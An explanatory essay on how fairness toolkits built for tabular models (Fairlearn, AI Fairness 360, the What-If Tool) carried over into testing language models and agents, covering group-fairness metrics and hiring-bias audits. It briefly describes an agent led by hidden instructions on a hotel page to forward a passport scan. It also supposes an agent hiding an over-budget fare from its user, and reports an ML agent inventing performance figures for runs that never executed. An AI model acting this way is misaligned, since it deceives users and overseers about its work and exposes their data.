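# What responsible AI tools for tabular models carried into agent safety

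## The toolkits of 2018 to 2021 and the models they were built for

Responsible AI toolkits are open-source libraries and dashboards that developers use to find out whether a machine-learning model treats some groups of people worse than others, where its errors are concentrated, and which parts of the input drove a prediction. IBM, Google and Microsoft released some of the best-known ones between 2018 and 2021, mainly for tabular models, which take a row of named features (age, income, number of credit cards) and return one label or number. Some of the people, code and ideas behind the toolkits later went into testing systems that write text, and then into testing AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. How much of the older method still works for agents depends on its assumptions, most of which can be illustrated with a single loan decision.

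### A loan decision and its parts

Microsoft and the consultancy EY worked through such a case with Fairlearn, one of the toolkits, in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020). They started from over 300,000 loan applications. Each application is a row of 121 features, covering personal details, existing credit, credit bureau information and real estate, with a label of 1 if the applicant went on to default and 0 if not. About 8% defaulted. The team set aside 30% of the rows for testing and trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees on the rest to predict the probability of default. The lender automatically rejects an application if this probability is above a chosen threshold and approves it otherwise.

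A tester has a row of features, a fixed model, a yes-or-no decision, a later record of repayment, and a column giving the applicant's sex. The model did not use sex as an input, but the team kept the column so they could compare decisions with repayment separately for men and women. Among test applicants who repaid, the model would have rejected 35% of the men and 27% of the women. Among those who defaulted, it would have approved 31% of the men and 37% of the women. Fairlearn's repair algorithms cut the larger of the two gaps from 8 percentage points to 1, with no statistically significant increase in the lender's costs.

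This makes the tester's job easy, because every quantity in that comparison comes from columns that already exist and the check requires only sorting and counting.

### What each toolkit did with the parts

Google released the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018. Wexler (2018), in *The What-If Tool*, presented it as a way to probe a model without writing code. The user picks one applicant, edits a value and reruns the prediction. For example, the user can change a woman's sex to male, or raise her income slightly, to see whether she would have got the loan. The tool can also find the most similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in a longer paper also called *The What-If Tool*, describe how it measures similarity. For a numeric column, it divides the difference between the two people by the column's standard deviation. For a categorical column,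 it adds nothing if the values match and a fixed penalty if they don't. By default, it sums these amounts over all the columns.

People used the tool for more than finding unfairness. A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 rows into it, noticed that changing one feature never changed the prediction, and traced this to a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model in production. Wexler and colleagues had at first hoped that journalists and activists would be among the users, but running the tool required a trained model and a dataset, so most users were technical.

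IBM released AI Fairness 360 later in September 2018. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) describe a toolkit built around a dataset object that holds the features, the labels and the "protected attributes", which are columns such as race or gender that divide people into groups. The user specifies which columns are which, which group has historically had the advantage, and which label is favourable, such as getting a loan. The first release could compute 71 metrics and offered nine algorithms for reducing disparities between groups by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished predictions. Each algorithm takes a dataset and returns one, so developers can chain them.

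Microsoft's tools arrived separately and came together later. InterpretML, which the company made open source in May 2019, deals with explanation. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, offer methods for explaining an existing model from outside (LIME and SHAP are the familiar names) alongside models that a person can read directly. Their own contribution of the readable kind, the Explainable Boosting Machine, has in its basic version the form

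$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value in column $j$, $f_j$ is a curve the algorithm learns for that column, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ converts between the sum and the expected outcome. A loan officer could look up how much the applicant's age, income, and each other column added to the total. The formula makes sense only if there are few columns and each one means the same thing in every row.

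Fairlearn began in May 2018 as a Microsoft project, according to Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, and has had independent governance since 2021. Its central function takes three lists of equal length, containing the true labels, the predictions and each person's group, and computes any chosen metric for each group, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. Fairlearn first served as companion code to a research paper on making yes-or-no classifiers fairer. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020) reports that when some of the researchers behind the paper took it to industry, they found that practitioners rarely needed that kind of fix. Many had models that ranked things or predicted quantities, and they commonly wanted help with assessment. The textbook case of a binary decision with a fairness constraint was therefore already a narrow fit for practice in 2020, before anyone tried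 to apply it to an agent.

Error Analysis, the last of the separate tools, started as a research project in 2018 and became open source on 18 February 2021. Microsoft's *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities* (2021) describes how the tool uses machine learning to divide a model's errors by feature. It produces a tree whose branches are cohorts, subsets of cases that share some features, each with its own error rate. Fairlearn users have to name the group they are worried about, whereas a lender using Error Analysis might discover an unsuspected cluster of mistakes among, say, young applicants with several recent loans.

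Customers then asked to use these tools in one interface. Microsoft recounts that its research and product teams met weekly for two to three months to design one. The result was the Responsible AI dashboard, which mesameki (2021), a Microsoft employee identified by username, presented in *Responsible AI dashboard* on 7 December. A user can define a cohort once and use it in all the components. In its documentation, Microsoft credits the fairness component to Fairlearn, the explanations to InterpretML and the cohort search to Error Analysis. The other components come from DiCE, which generates small changes to a row that would flip the prediction, and EconML, which estimates cause and effect from historical data. The documentation's example for DiCE is another loan application, in which an applicant called Taylor would have got the loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit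 cards.

The same documentation limits the Azure version of the dashboard to classification and regression models "trained on tabular structured data". These tools started with tabular data, but it was not a strict limit for all of them. The What-If Tool handled images from launch, when one demonstration sorted 250 face pictures by whether a model predicted that the person was smiling. Bellamy and colleagues allowed for unstructured data in their architecture. In 2023 Microsoft announced a preview of text and image support for its dashboard.

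The image version replaced rows with photographs, but little else had to change. Developers still check a model's output against recorded answers and compare error rates by subset. To test a model that detects objects, a developer compares the boxes it draws with the recorded correct boxes, called the ground truth, and counts a detection as right if the overlap exceeds a set percentage. The developer can then compare error rates across cohorts, such as pictures of people with skis or skateboards and pictures of people with bats or rackets. So the shape of the input was probably the easiest of the toolkits' assumptions to give up.

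### What the design takes for granted

Six others matter more for what came later. Each one shows up in the code or in how the makers ran their tests, though the makers did not present them as a list.

1. **One output from a fixed set.** AI Fairness 360 has a dedicated class for datasets in which every row gets one of two labels, favourable or unfavourable. The other toolkits also handle several classes or a number, but the tester still knows in advance every form the answer can take.
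2. **A recorded right answer.** Fairlearn's central function needs the true labels, and the What-If Tool's performance page has a control for naming the column that holds them. Even lending data has a hole here, since an applicant whom the lender turns away never gets the chance to repay or default.
3. **A known group column.** The model need not use the column, but the tester must have it. Error Analysis relaxes this a little, because the software searches for the cohorts, though it can only search among features that someone has recorded.
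4. **Independent cases.** Bellamy and colleagues shuffled their datasets into training, validation and test portions 25 times and averaged the results. That is a sensible procedure if rows are interchangeable and the decision on one applicant leaves the next applicant's row as it was.
5. **A test with no effect on the world.** Dudík and colleagues scored some 90,000 past applications without rejecting anybody. A What-If user can change an applicant's sex back and forth all afternoon.
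6. **One known use.** Dudík and colleagues assumed that a wrongful approval costs the lender 11.5 times as much as a wrongful rejection, partly because that ratio gives a conveniently simple metric. They could put a price on errors at all because they knew what the prediction was for, and they treated its consequences as "fully determined by this binary decision". They also point out that a lender might use the same prediction to set the interest rate, in which case the analysis would no longer take the form of a yes-or-no classification.

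The people who built the toolkits knew about many of these limits. Microsoft's 2020 paper on Fairlearn gives a chatbot that picks up hate speech from malicious users as an example of a fairness-related harm, but says Fairlearn can't mitigate harms of that sort. Both that paper and the lending study warn that no software toolkit will "solve" fairness. The six assumptions are therefore best read as conditions under which this kind of measurement works, not as claims about AI in general.

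The list omits deliberate attacks because the toolkits described so far don't deal with them. A separate IBM library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, covers attempts to fool a model with doctored inputs, corrupt its training data, copy the model, or extract information about the data behind it. LF AI (2020), a foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, took over this library in September 2020, along with IBM's AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360. IBM had put fairness and security under one "Trusted AI" label but in different libraries.

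### An agent books a trip

A language model is a neural network that continues a given text piece by piece. On its own, it can describe a flight to Berlin but cannot buy a ticket.

Suppose a user in Lisbon is going to a two-day conference in Berlin and asks a model to book a return flight for at most €300 and a hotel within walking distance of the venue. The developer has connected the model to a flight search, a web browser, the user's calendar and email, and a payment form. The model writes a request to the flight search. Ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next step. The model compares fares, opens the calendar, finds that the cheapest return clashes with a dinner, and searches again. It reads a few hotel pages, pays for a flight and a room, and emails the confirmation to the user.

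An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps in this way, calling tools and acting on what they return. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action, and a trace is the log of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results. Runs can be much longer than the one above. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that departs from a security policy ten steps into a fifty-step task, and describes finding that step by hand as arduous.

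Most of what made the loan easy to test is missing here. Instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs, the agent produces a string of messages and tool calls, nearly all of them free text. It also changes things in the world, such as when an airline sells a seat and a bank charges a card. No column records the correct trip, and dozens of bookings would be acceptable. A tester can check the €300 limit mechanically, but a judge must decide whether 25 minutes on foot counts as walking distance. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a run was a failure.

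There is also no longer a column recording the user's group. The user's name and home city may still hint at a nationality or religion, and the agent might choose different hotels because of it.

Neither the steps within an agent's run nor the runs themselves are independent. Each step builds on earlier ones, so if the agent misreads a date in the flight search, the hotel booking will be wrong too. If the agent buys the cheap seat on the first run, the seat may be gone on the second. Tests on the live booking site can also buy real tickets, so a tester who wants to avoid this has to build an imitation of the site first. The agent's use is also open-ended, and the same agent with the same tools may spend the next morning answering email from strangers.

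The tester can still usually hold the model fixed and vary the request. The tester can also still count failures and break them down by kind of case, once there is a judge to decide what a failure is. Counting used to be the whole job, but now it requires a good deal of work beforehand.

The range of possible harm is also wider. The loan model could do harm only by being wrong about someone. A thief could use the booking agent to spend money from a stolen card. Even with an honest user, the agent might read a hotel page with hidden instructions to forward the passport scan in the user's mailbox. Or, without anyone intending harm, the agent might fail to find a fare under €300, book one for €450 and leave the price out of its email. Agent safety is the work of measuring and preventing harm from what agents do, whether it comes from misuse, an attack or the agent's own behaviour. Harm from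 the agent's own behaviour is the closest to what the toolkits measured, but the resemblance is loose.

### Inheritance and resemblance

Much of agent safety came from security testing, where people try to break a system on purpose, and from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. So if an agent test resembles something in Fairlearn or Error Analysis, that alone is weak evidence that one came from the other, because anyone who counts failures will eventually want to know which cases they come from.

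Documented inheritance means a link based on shared code, shared authors or an explicit citation. The Responsible AI dashboard is a very clear example, since Microsoft's documentation lists the package behind nearly every component.

The dashboard lets a user edit an applicant's row and see how close the applicant came to the opposite decision, as Google's What-If Tool had three years earlier. But Microsoft credits this component to DiCE, which generates altered versions of the applicant, whereas the What-If Tool finds the most similar real person in the dataset. Google's tool may have influenced the people at Microsoft, but neither the credits nor the mechanism is evidence that it did.

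Wexler and colleagues cite AI Fairness 360 only in a list of tools with a similar capability, before explaining how their own differs. A citation like this shows that the later team knew of the earlier work, but only a citation for a method or definition would show that they built on it.

Whether a practice was inherited does not determine whether it works. A team can apply a lending metric to agents, fully acknowledge its source, and still get a meaningless number. Security testers can also independently develop a practice that does the same job as an old fairness check, but better.

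Microsoft released AgentRx in 2026 to find the step at which an agent's run went wrong. According to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, AgentRx converts the trace to a common format and checks each step against a set of constraints. A language model judge then uses the list of violations to pick the critical step. AgentRx looks like a descendant of Error Analysis, which also shows developers where failures occur when an average would hide them. PyPI's page for the *interpret-community* account lists 18 projects, including AgentRx and the packages for Error Analysis and the Responsible AI dashboard. This establishes that the tools have a common publisher, but not that they share code or authors, since a large company may well release unrelated tools through the same account. The link between AgentRx and Error Analysis is therefore worth following up, but this evidence does not document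 inheritance.

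## Group fairness: comparing decisions and errors between groups

Group fairness requires a model to give groups of people, such as men and women, similar results on a chosen measure. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 check it with three columns from the loan example: the decision, the recorded outcome and the applicant's group. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the measure, because a lender that equalizes one reasonable measure will usually make another unequal. This is still true if the lender replaces its decision trees with a language model.

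### One lender, three measures

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ if the lender approves an applicant, $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group, A or B. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Equalized odds requires the same approval rate among people who would repay ($y=1$), and also among people who would not ($y=0$):

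$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Predictive parity requires an approval to be equally reliable in both groups, so that the same share of approved applicants repay:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Suppose 200 people apply from each group, and 120 of those in A would repay but only 60 of those in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
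|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 108 of 120 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Would not repay, but approved | 20 of 80 (25%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |
| Approved overall | 128 of 200 (64%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Repay, among those approved | 108 of 128 (84%) | 54 of 89 (61%) |

The lender meets equalized odds exactly but misses the other two criteria by a wide margin. A rejected applicant from B can complain about the approval rates, and the lender can answer that it treated equally good borrowers the same. Anyone who buys the loans will notice that approved borrowers from B default two and a half times as often as those from A.

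In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. And if 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, a lender who approved exactly those people would violate parity. The paper also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only to people who would repay.

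### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that ties these quantities together. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay (its base rate), $PPV$ the share of approved applicants who repay, $FPR$ the share of non-repayers whom the lender approves, and $FNR$ the share of repayers whom it rejects. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

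This follows from counting the people in each cell of the table, so it holds for every model. If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$ but different $p$, their $FPR$ must differ, unless the lender makes no mistaken approvals.

If the lender above wants 84% of approved borrowers in B to repay, as in A, while still approving 90% of B's good borrowers, it can approve 64 people: 54 of the 60 who would repay and only 10 of the 140 who would not. That is 7% of those who would not repay, against 25% in A, and B's overall approval rate drops to 32%. If the lender instead wants equal approval rates, it has to approve 128 people in B. Only 60 people in B would repay, so at least 68 of those loans would default.

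Chouldechova worked this out in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Data on 6,150 defendants supported both claims. Since 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, a tool with equally reliable scores had to have unequal error rates.

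Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required that, within each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. They also required that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of the conditions can hold only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

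The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including by a human official. It therefore applies unchanged to a language model or an agent, provided there are groups, decisions and recorded outcomes, which may not exist.

### What practitioners did with the choice

A toolkit can compute all of these measures, but the user has to choose between them. Bellamy and colleagues say they included so many in AI Fairness 360 because no single metric is best in every context.

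Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed eleven practitioners who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each first built a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 while thinking aloud, and picked one to use on their own model.

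Nine of them regarded sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns, but none of the seven considered whether other columns might act as proxies for them. Hardt and colleagues had already rejected this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, because of such proxies.

Seven participants started out predicting a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Most then copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to work out what a particular metric or sensitive feature would imply. Many of these users therefore in effect accepted whatever measure the tutorial's author had used.

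The eleven participants had only half an hour and were using unfamiliar software, so their behavior is weak evidence about careful professional use. But in a survey that Deng and colleagues also ran, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution at work too. Only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness.

### A census table written out as sentences

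Some early fairness tests of language models had them make predictions from tabular data. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used the Adult dataset, a US census table included in AI Fairness 360. The testers turned each row into a sentence listing a person's age, education, occupation, race, sex and other attributes, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They reported the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions (the demographic parity difference) and the larger of the two gaps in equalized odds.

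On a test set in which men and women were equally likely to be high earners, the parity gap between the sexes was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. The equalized-odds gaps were 0.20 and 0.26. The test set had only 200 rows, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

The gaps grew when the testers made high-earning men more common in the test set. *DecodingTrust* treats this as evidence of bias, but part of the increase comes from the test set itself. If the share of high earners in the test set is 50 points higher among men than among women, even a perfect predictor will have a parity gap of 0.5. The equalized-odds gap is better evidence here because a perfect predictor would have none. For GPT-4, it reached 0.95 on a skewed test set.

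Adding 16 solved examples to the prompt, balanced between high-earning men and women, cut that gap from 0.95 to 0.27, and 32 examples cut it to 0.13. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 75%. This repair resembles the toolkits' methods for rebalancing training data, but it is new in that it doesn't retrain the model.

The old metrics worked here because the testers kept the tabular format, in which each case has one answer from a fixed set, a recorded label, and a group column. People mostly use language models for tasks that don't fit this format.

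### Pairs of applicants who differ only in name

Hiring is a more realistic use, and it has legal consequences. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite the ruling in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* as one reason for auditing fourteen language models.

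Gao and colleagues took their method from labour economics rather than from the toolkits. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or White names and compared how many got a call back. Gao and colleagues replaced the employers with models. They made 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job postings, with each pair identical except for the name, and told each model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

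The tester cannot compute equalized odds or predictive parity, because there is no label for which of these imaginary candidates would have done the job well. But the two candidates in a pair have the same qualifications, so the base rates are equal by construction. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions in Kleinberg's theorem, and because qualifications are matched, demographic parity does not ignore merit here. The pairs isolate the effect of the name, so the test misses disparities with other causes, such as a model marking down everyone with a career gap when women have more career gaps.

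Only pairs with split decisions contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a "yes" to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 2.12% of all pairs. A field experiment with human employers at 108 large companies had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

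Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training may explain it. That is plausible, but their data include only one model from the older generation.

Other studies don't all agree on the direction of the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which has a Japanese setting, describes higher scores for women as widespread. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job adverts in male-dominated fields, and suggests that the direction may depend on how the tester frames the task. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an earlier large experiment in which models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

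*Can AI Judge You?* also reports that in one preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, ties and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as the demographic effects under study. A gap of one or two points is hard to interpret if swapping the order of two résumés can produce a gap of similar size. Gao and colleagues avoid the order problem by presenting one candidate at a time, but they use a single fixed prompt.

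### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines how much a prompt can matter. Earlier studies had found that a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove the gaps. Karvonen and Marks reproduced this with short, simple prompts. They then kept the anti-bias sentence and added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

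Interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. With a description of Meta's culture, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o all developed racial gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, and adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. The gaps persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which had seemed the likely cause.

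So a finding of no gap may apply to little beyond the prompt the tester used. The lack of a gap in GPT-5.4-mini's results may be real, but it comes from one prompt that had no culture description or quota.

Deleting names from résumés would not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal things other than race. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

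Their repair works inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, $v$. Karvonen and Marks average these lists over prompts about each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and take the difference between the averages as a direction, $u$, which they rescale to length 1. They also compute $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model runs, they replace $v$ with

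$$v' = v - (\langle v,u \rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along $u$. Every candidate then sits at the same neutral point between the groups, and the rest of $v$ stays as it was. This usually brought the gap below 1% and always below 2.5%. It also worked on the résumés with colleges, although the directions came from a separate set of made-up scenarios. The cost on a test of general knowledge was under half a point for two of the models and 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

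The method needs access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model cannot use it. It also covers only the groups that someone thought to find a direction for, which here were Black and White, male and female.

### From one decision to a hiring process

Employers usually hire through a series of decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency with five years of data, follows candidates through seven stages, including automated processing, the judgement of human analysts and the employers' own decisions. It notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but not of the process around them. Auditing the whole process can change the findings. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), an end-to-end audit in public employment found parity between men and women overall,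 which hid disparities by age, by salary level and for combinations of traits. The same review cites a study of 30,384 evaluations with clean pairs of résumés that found race and gender effects close to zero. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, apply the wider view to agents. They set up hiring committees in which language models act as members such as the recruiter, technical lead and hiring manager. The members assess a candidate privately, argue, request further investigation and vote. A screening committee passes candidates on to an executive committee. Zhao and colleagues altered real CVs in controlled ways, such as changing the name, university or hobby or adding an employment gap, and collected over 311,000 records.

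They keep group fairness as one of six ways of reading each record and cite Hardt and colleagues for it, so the borrowing is documented. Another compares matched versions of a CV, as in the name tests. The remaining four cover the private assessments and requests for investigation, the stage at which candidates drop out, the changes during debate, and the design of the committee.

Final hiring rates often looked balanced even when the process did not. For example, candidates with career gaps drew more suspicion in private assessments and more sceptical requests for investigation, but their hiring rates did not differ much from those of other candidates. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, the process readings were 2.7 to 4.7 times as high as the outcome readings. That ratio depends on how they normalized different quantities, so it does not mean three or four times as much harm. Nobody carried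 out the investigations, which were only requests on a form. Whether suspicion is unfair when it doesn't change the decision is partly a moral question, but for real candidates an extra investigation could mean a delay or an interview that others don't face.

Zhao and colleagues used the diagnosis to write instructions for the problems they had found, such as requiring job-relevant evidence before an agent treats a career gap as a risk. With these instructions, their total measure of unfairness fell by 72.3%, while the hiring rate changed by less than 2 percentage points.

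### The case that a general-purpose model cannot be fair

All of these studies start by specifying a use for the model. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that attempts to establish group fairness fail without a specified use, even with better data or measurement. Their argument has four parts, some much stronger than others.

Fairness through unawareness, which means withholding a protected attribute such as sex from a model, is impractical for language models. A lender can delete the sex column from its data, but nobody can delete sex from the text of the internet. Deletion can also remove information that a text needs. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, removing her origin removes the explanation. This limitation matters little, since deleting the column was a poor safeguard for tabular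 models as well. Anthis and colleagues themselves mention the Apple Card. After couples noticed that wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands, the card's issuer defended itself by saying that it did not consider gender.

Equal exposure can be a poor measure of fairness to the people who produce content. A search engine can be fair to San Francisco's coffee shops by giving them comparable exposure, and so can a chatbot that recommends coffee shops. But if a user asks how to roast coffee beans and the chatbot answers from websites the user never visits, none of those websites gets any exposure. Because their exposure is equal, the measure gives a perfect score to an outcome the producers would probably not consider fair. This objection seems right, though it applies to fairness in ranking and recommendation more than to decisions about applicants.

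The main argument is that different populations and tasks call for different fairness measures and different protected groups. Sex should not affect a loan decision but may be essential to a medical one, so removing it from the model to make lending fair would harm patients. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across all data distributions, and they consider it infeasible with current methods to adjust a model precisely for one task at a time. The edit by Karvonen and Marks, a year later, partly addresses this, because an employer can switch it on for hiring and leave it off elsewhere. But it covers one task and two attributes, and somebody would have to repeat the work for each new task.

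Two components that each pass a fairness test can form a system that fails it. This matters especially for agents, which consist of many steps and often several models. Certifying the parts is therefore not enough to show that the whole system is fair, but a tester can still measure the whole system, as Zhao and colleagues did with their committees.

"Impossibility" is therefore a strong word for the conclusion. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem, whereas Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might get around the obstacles, and that nobody has quantified how far a model could partly satisfy the measures. They do establish fairly well that no one can certify a general-purpose model as fair for all uses. They recommend tests for specific contexts, more information from developers about real use, and AI assistance to cover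 more contexts than people could by hand. The hiring studies are examples of such context-specific tests.

### Agents that build models

Machine-learning engineering agents take a dataset and a task description, write code, train models and return the best one. The result is an ordinary classifier, so a tester can check it with the same group fairness metrics used for tabular models.

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two such agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a model that tells malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using over 17,000 images of skin conditions. They used four instructions of increasing detail. The first described the task in a dermatologist's everyday words, the second added a request to be fair across skin tones, the third named the fairness measure, and the fourth also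 suggested methods such as giving under-represented groups more weight. Each agent ran seven times on each instruction, for 56 runs.

They tested the resulting models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. A model that guesses has an AUC of 50%. They measured fairness as the gap in AUC between the skin tones with the best and worst results. A tester needs both the AUC and the gap, because a model that guesses on every image has no gap.

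Instructing the agents to make their models fair did not reliably make them fairer. Every model built by an agent scored at least 10 points lower than the dermatologists' decisions, and all had a much larger gap between skin tones than the best pipeline written by human experts. AIDE's code ignored skin tone under the two simpler instructions. When the instruction named the fairness measure, three of its seven pipelines tried to improve it, and when the instruction suggested methods, all seven did. The gap still did not shrink, because results for the darkest skin were often close to guessing and giving those images more weight could not fix that. Both agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, so newer models might do better.

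The study also found that some AIDE runs finished without executing any pipeline successfully because of a bug, and the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures. No group metric would catch this failure, because metrics such as AUC by skin tone evaluate the model that an agent delivers, not what the agent did or said along the way.

### When nobody recorded the group

Richter and colleagues could compare skin-tone groups only because they chose images annotated with skin tone. MLE-bench, a popular benchmark for this kind of agent, includes a melanoma task, but its data has no skin-tone labels, so testers cannot make the same comparison there. Missing group labels are a common problem, and testers have found several ways to work around them, each with drawbacks.

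Testers can pay someone to add group labels, as was done for the skin datasets. They can also write the group into the input, as in the name tests. This second method works for almost any text, but it replaces real users with invented ones, and a name is a rough signal of a group.

A third option is to estimate the group if it is unknown when the model is in use. The toolkit in *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trains a second classifier to do this and sets a separate approval threshold for each estimated group. It still needs the true groups in the data used to set those thresholds. The toolkit also extends group metrics to text and image classifiers, which Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 do not support.

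Guessing people's groups can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tester guesses the group of each of the 400 loan applicants and gets 20% of each group wrong, with errors unrelated to the lender's decisions. The measured approval rates are then about 60% and 48% instead of 64% and 44.5%, which shrinks the gap from 19.5 points to about 12. If the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

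Disaggregated evaluation therefore still works without the column, but the tester has to construct the groups instead of looking them up. (Cohorts that are not social groups, such as long tasks or tasks that use a browser, are easier to construct because the log usually contains what defines them.) For the booking agent, a tester could request the same Berlin trip under different names and compare the prices paid and the distances from the hotel to the venue. Two runs under the same name may also end in different hotels, so the tester would need to repeat the request many times under each name to measure that variation.

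## Ground truth: from recorded labels to judged outputs

To compare error rates between groups, a tester needs a column for group and a column of correct answers, such as who later defaulted. A chatbot's reply or an agent's run comes with no such record, so a person, rule or model has to judge it afterwards. These judgments aren't necessarily less reliable than recorded answers, many of which were doubtful for reasons fairness researchers had explained by 2019.

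### What a label did, and what it measured

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, a chapter of the Fairlearn toolkit's user guide, calls this column the "true label". Equalized odds compares predictions among people with the same label, so a wrong label puts a person in the wrong comparison.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from automated decisions start with such a label. They use the term "construct" for something a developer wants to measure but can't observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. The developer has to infer it from something observable, which requires assumptions. COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition counts some innocent people as reoffenders and misses the many crimes that lead to no arrest.

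Suppose 40 of every 100 defendants reoffend in each of two groups, and the police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A but three quarters of those in group B. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 40 reoffenders in each group. Scored against arrests, it would seem to have wrongly flagged 20 of the 80 people without an arrest in A (25%) and 10 of the 70 in B (14%), so it would fail equalized odds without having made a mistake. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pass, although it would flag 20 people in A and 30 in B when both groups reoffend at the same rate. The toolkit can't show which tool predicts reoffending correctly, because the arrest column is its only data on who reoffended.

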